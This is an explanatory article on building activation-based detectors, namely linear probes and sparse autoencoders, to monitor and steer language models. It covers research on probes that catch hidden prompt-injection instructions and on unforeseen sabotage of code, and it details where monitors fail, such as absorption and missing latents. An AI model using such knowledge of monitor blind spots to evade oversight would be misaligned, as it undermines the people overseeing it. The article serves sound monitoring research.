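# Detecting Features in Transformer Activations to Monitor and Steer Language Models

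## Hidden states, features and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, which carry information about the text, such as its sentiment or whether a statement in it is true. Researchers and developers use these numbers to monitor and steer models. To monitor a model, they compute a score from the numbers for some property, such as "this request seeks help with a cyberattack", and flag or block the text when the score is high. To steer a model, they alter the numbers while it runs to change what it writes. Both practices depend on how the numbers represent properties of the text.

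### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models today are decoder transformers, a type of network that processes text from left to right. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave open models the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to see which hour they would predict. A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here each of the seven words can count as one token. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table that it learned in training. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. At this point "Wednesday" has the same vector as in any other sentence.

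The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + update

This running sum, one per token, is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can still read what an early layer wrote, unless a layer in between cancelled it. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "Wednesday" therefore can't hold information from the later words "at around", but the vector at "around", the last token, can hold information from the whole prompt.

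After the last layer the model compares the final token's vector, h, with an output vector u_y for every token y in its vocabulary. The formula, which appears in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), is

Pr(next token = y) ∝ exp(h · u_y)

where h · u_y is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The model picks a token, perhaps "8", appends it to the text and starts again.

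*What are They Thinking?* (2026) shows how much the layers contribute. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues trained detectors for the concept of ambition on the vector of the last token in short texts. Before the first layer of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to chance (50%), because the last token without its context carries almost no information about the concept. Accuracy rose to 81% after layer 1 and 91% after layer 15.

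### Features as directions

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that a transformer holds for one token after a given layer. The train prompt has seven tokens and the model has 32 layers, so the prompt produces 224 hidden states. A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's processing, that someone can name and that the hidden state may represent, such as "this is a weekday", "this review is hostile" or "this request seeks help with a cyberattack". A direction is a vector of length one in the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states.

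According to the linear representation hypothesis, many features correspond to directions, and the more strongly a feature is present, the further the hidden state lies along its direction. The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularising the modern version. They also give a reason for caution about the early results: one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the problems in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

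As Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied whether the hidden states of a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves represented the position on the board. Directions separating black stones from white had an accuracy of only 62–75%, but directions separating "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The hidden states did encode the board linearly, but a researcher who had defined the feature only by color would have concluded that they did not. Other groups have since found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places and, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) records, for the truth of statements across several topics.

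The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, as the counterexamples below show. The weak form, that some features are directions, is true but close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. This is also sensible for anyone building a detector, because a direction for truth in one model is weak evidence that a direction for cyberattack requests exists in another.

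A model may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. These directions overlap slightly, but any one text activates only a few of the features, so the overlaps seldom add up to much.

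### Features that do not fit

Some features need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months likewise. A circle needs two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated one-dimensional features, so they needed a way to tell the two cases apart. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. The weekday circle is much closer to irreducible than latitude and longitude, which split into two one-dimensional features.

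Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to compute. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 combinations correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything outside the plane to its average value. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as swapping the entire hidden state.

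It is unclear whether the positions between days on the circle carry meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the hidden state slightly towards Sunday, as though those positions represented times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the state by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Their results favour seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful in between. However, they examined only this ring, and weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

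A single direction is still enough to detect "Tuesday", because the seven days form tight clusters on a circle, like the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the others. However, no single direction captures the cyclic order of the days.

A different kind of exception is facts that the model has learned but does not store in linear form. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) modelled relations such as country to capital as a linear map from one hidden state to another. The map worked for pairs that often appear together in the training data but failed for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

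### From a dot product to a decision

If a feature has a direction w, the dot product of w with a hidden state h measures how far h lies along it. A linear probe, the simplest trained detector, adds an offset b:

score = w · h + b

As an example with three dimensions instead of 4,096, let h = (3, −1, 2), w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −3. The dot product is 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4, and adding b gives a score of 0.4. Many probes then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here gives about 0.60. Abdelwahab and colleagues declare a concept present when this number is above a threshold of 0.5, so this example would count as a detection. They also apply the probe after every word of a story, and its output tends to rise above 0.5 during a sentence that implies ambition and fall again afterwards. Probes are appealing largely because this arithmetic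 takes very little computation compared with running the model.

To judge a detector one needs examples with known answers. The ten requests and scores below are invented.

| Request | Seeks help with an attack? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write malware that locks a hospital's files | yes | 0.95 |
| Get me into my neighbour's router | yes | 0.88 |
| Explain how a famous computer worm spread | no | 0.74 |
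| Draft an email that tricks people out of bank logins | yes | 0.69 |
| Find a way into this company's payroll server | yes | 0.57 |
| Reset the password on my own laptop | no | 0.52 |
| Recommend a virus scanner | no | 0.31 |
| Make this program invisible to my victim's virus scanner | yes | 0.26 |
| Fix the loop in my spreadsheet macro | no | 0.12 |
| Suggest a recipe for lentil soup | no | 0.04 |

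At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags six requests, including two of the five harmless ones, so the false positive rate (the share of negatives wrongly flagged) is 40%. It misses one of the five attacks, so the false negative rate (the share of positives missed) is 20%. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate drops to zero, but the false negative rate rises to 60%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, and the positive scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives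 1. Accuracy is a poor substitute when the feature is rare, because if one request in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every attack.

### From thermometers to controls

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the practice of reading hidden states with small classifiers its present form and the name "probe". Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier at every layer of image networks to predict what the picture showed, without letting the probes' training change the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

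In that result, information about the picture becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. The amount of information does not grow, because later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself does. The same holds for text. The words of a request for malware already contain the fact that it is one, and a successful probe on layer 15 means that the model has put that fact into a form that one dot product can extract.

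Language researchers soon trained probes for parts of speech and verb tense, and later for truth, place and time. Around 2023, researchers began using the same directions to change models' outputs. Turner and colleagues shifted the sentiment of generated text by adding vectors to hidden states, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which steered its answers towards the bridge. By 2026, Abdelwahab and colleagues were proposing to run many probes that need little compute side by side as continuous monitors. Each of these uses requires more of a direction than the previous one, and papers have not always distinguished between these requirements.

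### Decoding, use and control

A detector with a high AUROC shows that a feature can be decoded from the hidden state on the data tested. Two further claims are that the model uses the feature to compute its output and that changing the feature will change the output. Papers often move from one of these three claims to the next without separate evidence.

A model does not always use the information that can be decoded from its hidden states. GPT-2's hidden states contain the weekday circle, yet it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems that Engels and colleagues set. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal components contributed to a probe's score on a given prompt and which contributed to the next token. They then tested the effect of deleting the components that contributed to only one of the two. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, deleting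 the probe-only components cut the average score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the most likely next token. Deleting the token-only components changed that token every time and left the score at about 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only components changed the token in a quarter of cases.

This striking result is partly due to how the components were selected. The probe-only list includes only components that the tracing method had already rated unimportant for the next token. When Palit and colleagues deleted the components common to both lists, the toxicity score fell even further and the token changed in 38% of cases, so some of what a probe reads does affect the output. The experiment also checked only one token, so it could miss a feature that affects later words.

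Whether a model uses a direction also differs from whether editing that direction changes the output. A model may hold the same information in several places, so that editing one copy does little. This is why Engels and colleagues averaged out everything outside the weekday plane before measuring the effect of their edit. Conversely, a large enough push along almost any vector will disturb the output, whether or not the model normally relies on that vector.

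In the train prompt, for example, the hidden state's position in the weekday plane varies slightly but systematically with time of day. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state at the weekday token up to halfway towards the neighbouring day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the plane, the prediction became 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

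*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds a mathematical reason not to equate a probe's weights with a steering vector, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. Suppose the hidden states are rescaled so that one coordinate becomes ten times larger. A shift along that coordinate must also grow tenfold to represent the same change, while the probe's weight on it must shrink tenfold to give the same score.

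Decoding a feature from the activations is enough for a monitor that only raises flags, provided the decoding stays accurate on new text. Steering requires that changing the activations changes the model's output as intended, which only an intervention can establish.

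## Fitting a detector from labelled examples

To fit a supervised detector, researchers label a set of texts as having the feature or lacking it, run the model on each text, save a hidden state, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Finding the direction can take seconds on an ordinary processor, but building the dataset takes most of the work and is where most things can go wrong.

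### Defining the feature and collecting examples

A detector can't be more precise than its labels, so the labels need to distinguish features such as "mentions hacking" and "seeks help with a cyberattack". Abdelwahab and colleagues drafted a definition of each concept, had a language model generate examples without using the definition, and labelled those examples independently. When their labels relied on something missing from the definition, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage. Even so, when four annotators labelled 397 examples for ambition, only 360 passed a filter for agreement.

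The definition must also specify which event counts as positive. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They labelled a moment positive if the latest material contained such an instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it. Detecting whether the model has been hijacked would require different labels on the same transcripts.

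If every positive example concerns computers and every negative one concerns cooking, a detector of computer vocabulary will get a perfect score. A contrast dataset prevents this by matching positives and negatives on everything except the feature. To build one for ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues took sentences from books in Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, as templates and had a language model write two new texts from each, one showing ambition and one not. In one pair, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something. After a prompted classifier relabelled every text, the team kept only pairs with opposite labels and removed any pair containing a word such as "ambitious" or "aspire", which left 11,854 examples.

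Hard negatives are negative examples that closely resemble positive ones. For a cyberattack detector, they include questions about how a famous worm spread or how to reset one's own password. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) built test sets that pair each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a detector that responds only to the topic scores no better than chance. Pairing does not remove every confound, since the two replies may still differ in length or tone.

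### Holding out data

Researchers set aside part of the data for testing. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. When there is less data, researchers often use cross-validation. They might divide the examples into five parts, fit the detector on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing.

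Related examples must stay in the same part of the data split. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes probes for motives stated in short texts about events. The researchers saved the final token's hidden state after every third layer, fitted a logistic regression at each, and kept all texts about the same event in one part. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the event. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), 4,000 training states came from only 80 sentences, so the researchers held out one whole sentence at a time when tuning their probe.

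### The mean difference

The simplest method averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean of the positives and μ₋ the mean of the negatives. The usual threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means.

If the positives are (2, 1) and (3, 1) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (1, −1), the means are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), and their difference is w = (2, 1). The point halfway between the means is (1.5, 0.5), and its score, 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, is the threshold. A new hidden state (2, 0) scores 4, which is above the threshold, so the detector classifies the feature as present. Dividing both w and the threshold by the length of w turns w into a unit vector and leaves every decision unchanged.

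The mean difference needs no optimisation and can be used with very few examples, but it treats all coordinates as equally noisy and uncorrelated. If a coordinate varies widely for reasons unrelated to the feature, it can dominate the score even when the means differ only slightly along it.

### The first principal component of differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To apply it to contrast pairs, take the difference dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ within each pair and choose

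w = the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (dᵢ · v)²

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels what they share, such as their topic. The method assumes that the feature is the largest source of the remaining variation. Pairing (2, 1) with (0, 1) and (3, 1) with (1, −1) gives differences of (2, 0) and (2, 2). Their first component is about (0.85, 0.53), close to the mean difference, which is about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to unit length.

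Standard PCA software, however, first subtracts the average of its inputs, and the average of these differences is the mean difference. That leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), whose first component is (0, 1). Along that direction, the positive (2, 1) and the negative (0, 1) get the same score. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a variant that pairs hidden states at random. The class difference then occurs with both signs and roughly averages out, so subtracting the average removes little of it. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary in any case, so researchers need labels to tell which end means "present".

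PCA also fails when the feature accounts for little of the variation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for true and false statements along the directions of highest variance, without taking differences first. The two groups overlapped, but probes trained with labels separated them with an AUROC above 0.95, so truth must lie along directions of lower variance.

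### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, pᵢ = sigmoid(w · hᵢ + b), and chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of examples and yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

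The method assumes that the log-odds of the feature rise steadily along one direction, but nothing about the shape of the two groups. Examples close to the boundary influence the fit most, which is one reason to include hard negatives in training. The method does badly when no straight boundary fits, for example when the positives surround the negatives.

A detector can become overconfident when a straight boundary separates the examples perfectly. The weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −3.5 classify all four examples correctly. Multiplying both by ten changes no decision but lowers the sum, so without the penalty the weights would grow without limit. The tenfold increase would raise the probability for the new state (2, 0) from 0.62 to 0.99 with no new evidence.

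### The Fisher discriminant

The Fisher discriminant, also called linear discriminant analysis, corrects the mean difference for noise:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a table of how the coordinates vary together among examples of the same class. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot within a class. In the worked example, Σ_W has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), its inverse has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), and w = (10, 6). The threshold is 18 and the new state (2, 0) scores 20, so the decision is the same as before. The two methods give different decisions for a more distant state, (4, −4). Its score is 4 with the mean difference, above the threshold of 3.5, but 16 with the Fisher discriminant, below the threshold of 18.

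If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance and are equally common, no other rule makes fewer errors on average. But for hidden states with 4,096 entries, Σ_W contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The standard remedy is to replace Σ_W with Σ_W + λI, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the Fisher direction approaches the direction of the mean difference, so using the mean difference is equivalent to making λ very large.

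Ying and colleagues compared the mean difference, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant on Llama-3.3-70B. They judged each method by how well a detector trained on one kind of truth, such as logical truth, worked on the others. They chose logistic regression, but they tested only one model and one feature, so the result may not hold for other detectors.

### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own hidden states, so researchers usually fit a separate detector at many layers and compare them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to detect whether a task requires an external tool, such as a calculator. They counted a task as positive if the model failed it without tools. They fitted the probes on 900 tasks, using the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, and tested them on 2,250 others. The table gives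 the AUROC for the middle layer, the last layer and all layers joined into one long vector. It also shows how far the AUROC for the joined layers falls with only 90 training tasks.

| Model | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers | All layers, 90 tasks | Numbers per task, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.894 | 0.813 | 59,392 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.948 | 0.894 | 94,720 |
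| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.927 | 0.823 | 135,168 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.882 | 209,920 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.887 | 332,800 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.936 | 0.826 | 663,552 |

The middle layer slightly outperforms the last in four of the six models. Joining all layers improves on the better of the two by about 0.03. Performance also levels off after the middle layers in other sweeps. The ambition probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues gained only one percentage point of accuracy between layers 15 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), the error in predicting how much text a model had left to write fell mostly in the middle third of the network and changed little after that.

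This pattern has exceptions. For hidden malicious instructions, Dong and colleagues found that the best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. The best layer also depends on the feature. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Palit and colleagues found the steepest rise in probe scores at layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. A middle layer is a sensible first guess, but a sweep across layers takes little compute.

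A direction fitted at one layer may not work at another. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed mean differences at every layer of 29 models for 17 concepts. Directions from the start and end of a stretch of layers in which a concept becomes separable had an average cosine of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.97. Detectors from the layer just after such a stretch usually beat those from the layer where the classes were furthest apart. However, they did no better than detectors from other layers of similar depth, so the gain came from using a later layer.

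The best-scoring of many layers also looks better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. Dong and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on their strictest test, and 0.977 for Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They picked each model's layer by its result on that same test, so the figures are probably a little high. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own probes. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used a cleaner procedure, choosing the layer on two random seeds, scoring it on the third, and then rotating the seeds. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 mean-difference probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and selected six of them by AUROC on one dataset before testing them further.

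### Choosing the token

Researchers usually fit a detector to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because that state can draw on everything before it. In chat models, the prompt typically ends with a few formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. Dong and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signals near that boundary. The signals could persist after the model wrote out its reasoning, but they weakened after it wrote a tool call.

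A detector's accuracy can also depend on the token's distance from the relevant text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.4% accuracy at the end of the prompt, 83.5% at the fifth generated token and 75.4% at the twentieth. A detector for the user's request should therefore be applied at the end of the prompt, and one for the model's reply needs training examples taken from replies.

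The alternative is to average the hidden states of all tokens. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the average gave higher accuracy than the last token at most layers. It reached 87% even before the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. The average at that point reflects only which words occur, so vocabulary alone must predict much of the ambition label, despite the careful pairing.

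### How many examples

Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect three features, which were high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the first two features, but by up to 0.21 for instruction following.

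The explanation is how varied a feature is. Whichever feature it detected, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a single kind of conversation to make half its eventual gain on that kind. Features differed in how well training on one kind carried over to others. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction following, where unjustified refusals and contradictions of a supplied document are both failures, they scored 0.80. Before generating thousands of examples, someone building a cyberattack detector could run the same test by training a probe on phishing requests and checking whether its score stays high on malware requests. Checkervarty's fitted sizes are estimates from one researcher's experiments, but the ordering of the features held on three smaller models and on real conversations.

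Positive examples may be much scarcer than negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained detectors for spam and for dishonest answers. With one to ten positives, using every available negative instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by about 0.05 for their five best detectors, but the benefit nearly disappeared at 50 to 150 positives. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding enough synthetic examples to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the detectors worse, perhaps because the detectors fitted the language model's style. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and detectors for rare misbehaviour may need far more examples.

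### Why regularisation matters

A linear probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights. With 100 examples, fitting the labels exactly means solving 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which generally have infinitely many solutions. Exact solutions exist even for random labels, so a perfect score on the training examples doesn't show that the probe has learned the feature. Sun and colleagues similarly had 900 tasks and up to 663,552 numbers per task.

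Regularisation selects among the solutions by penalising large weights. A large weight on a coordinate that barely varies lets a probe fit chance patterns in the training set, and hidden states have many such coordinates. Ying and colleagues estimate that their 8,192-dimensional states have an effective dimensionality below 200. In the Qwen3-1.7B probe of Sun and colleagues, increasing the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10,000 raised the test AUROC from 0.863 to 0.894. At 100,000 it fell to 0.879, because a heavy enough penalty also suppresses the feature. Performance changed little over the wide range in between, so λ needs only rough tuning, on data outside the final test set.

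Even with regularisation, a detector can learn a feature other than the intended one if it happens to match the labels. When Dong and colleagues trained a detector on few examples, the AUROC on the training data rose quickly while the AUROC on unseen attacks, tasks and instructions lagged behind. More examples narrowed the gap, and with 256 the AUROC on the unseen cases reached 0.909.

### Following a detector through a text

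A fitted detector can score every token, not only the last. The table shows the scores that the worked example's detector, w = (2, 1) and b = −3.5, gives to invented hidden states for the words "Ana trained nightly to win gold. Rain fell."

| Latest word | Hidden state | Score | Sigmoid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| trained | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| nightly | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.0 | 0.50 |
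| to | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| win | (2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| gold | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Rain | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| fell | (0.5, 0) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

Each output depends only on the words so far. At "trained", the sentence might still end without expressing any ambition, and at "Rain", the hidden state still contains some information from the previous sentence.

Abdelwahab and colleagues ran this procedure on 50 generated stories of 32 sentences each. Each story had three ten-sentence paragraphs that avoided ambition, and the two sentences linking them implied it without using the word. They applied a probe from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B after every word, then aligned the stories sentence by sentence and averaged the outputs. The average also rose and fell around 0.5, with more variation at the start of sentences, where the meaning is less clear. They also ran probes for ambition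 and investigation together on one passage, and each responded to a different part of the same sentence. But averaging over 50 stories smooths out individual errors, so the curve does not show how often the probe would raise a false alarm in a single story.

They repeated the test with a running average of all hidden states up to each word, using probes trained on averages. These probes had done better on the short texts, but in the stories the rise and fall disappeared, because one ambitious sentence has little effect on an average over several hundred words.

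## Detectors that need no labelled examples of the feature

A probe can detect a feature only if someone has thought of it and collected examples of it. If a model has learned to sabotage code in a way nobody foresaw, there will be no dataset to train a probe on. Researchers have therefore looked for detectors they can build without labels. The most studied is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a hidden state into many candidate features. Two other kinds of tool translate the hidden state into words.

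### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes a hidden state and outputs an approximate copy of it, built from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 latents for the 4,096-dimensional hidden states after layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE has more latents than the hidden state has dimensions, so it might separate features that the model stores in superposition.

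The encoder first computes an activation for each latent i:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and bᵢ is an offset. This is a linear probe whose negative scores become zero, so the SAE amounts to 65,536 probes running side by side. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the active latents:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector, usually of length one, and c is a fixed vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, over many millions of hidden states,

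‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Training uses no labels.

Some SAEs use a different sparsity rule. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations. Researchers call the average number of active latents per token L0, which is typically between 20 and 200.

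An SAE's reconstruction of a hidden state is never perfect, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes each hidden state as the reconstruction plus an error term. If part of a feature lies in the error term, no combination of latents can fully recover it.

### An example with three latents

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and an SAE has three latents, which respond to computing, attacks and cooking. Let every offset bᵢ be −0.25, c be zero and λ be 0.8. The table shows the activations for the hidden state h = (2.2, 1.6).

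| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 0.75 |
| Attack | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.75 |
| Cooking | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The reconstruction is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 1.75 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.4). It falls short of h by (0.4, 0.2), which gives a reconstruction loss of 0.2. The penalty is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, so the total loss is 2.2. With offsets of zero, the activations would be 1 and 2 and the reconstruction would be exact, but the penalty would be 2.4, and so would the total. For this hidden state, the inexact reconstruction therefore has the lower total loss.

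The encoder vector is used to detect a latent in the hidden state, and the decoder vector is used to add it. The two differ here because the decoder vectors for computing and attack overlap. For example, the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) is twice the attack decoder vector and contains no computing. Its dot product with the computing decoder vector is 1.2, which is a false alarm, but its dot product with the computing encoder vector is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because the encoder vector subtracts the attack latent's contribution.

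The decoder vector is the better choice for changing a hidden state. Adding the decoder vector (1, 0) raises the computing score by 1 and leaves the attack score unchanged. Adding the encoder vector (1, −0.75) would also lower the attack score by about 0.94. Steering methods that clamp a latent (fix its activation at a chosen value) therefore change the hidden state along the decoder vector.

### How latents get their names

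The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the usual way of naming them in a 2025 Google DeepMind report. They show a language model texts that activate a latent most strongly, less strongly and not at all, and ask what kind of text the latent responds to. To test the description, they give the model new texts and have it estimate the latent's activation on each. The latent's interpretability score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

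Averaging these scores over all latents can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which thousands of an SAE's latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. The average score would still be excellent, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent activates.

A plausible label can still be wrong about the texts that matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those prompts. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label should have specified English.

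Another latent picked out examples related to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That label was too narrow, and anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed the latent.

### When latents and features do not match

A dictionary may divide the hidden states into different features than people would, and better labels would not fix this. For example, it might split a cyberattack feature into separate latents for phishing, malware and password theft. A detector that used only one of these latents would miss the other attacks.

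Absorption is a subtler failure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but the penalty is higher for two active latents than for one. Training can therefore add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, after which the general latent no longer activates on that word. The general latent might detect 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. To find such gaps, Karvonen and colleagues look for words on which a linear probe detects the first letter, the main latents for that letter do not, and some other latent contributes much of the probe's score.

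The newer Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption but reconstruct activations slightly less accurately. In the other designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew.

A feature may also have no latent at all. It is hard to know how often this happens in a real model, because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. In real models, SAEs with some components frozen at random values still detected features well, so a good detection score is weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

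### SAE latents against ordinary probes

It was nevertheless reasonable to expect SAEs to improve detectors. A probe on a few meaningful latents has far fewer weights than one on the raw hidden state, so it should fit fewer chance patterns and do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differ from the training data. Such a probe still needs labels to choose and weight the latents, but perhaps not many.

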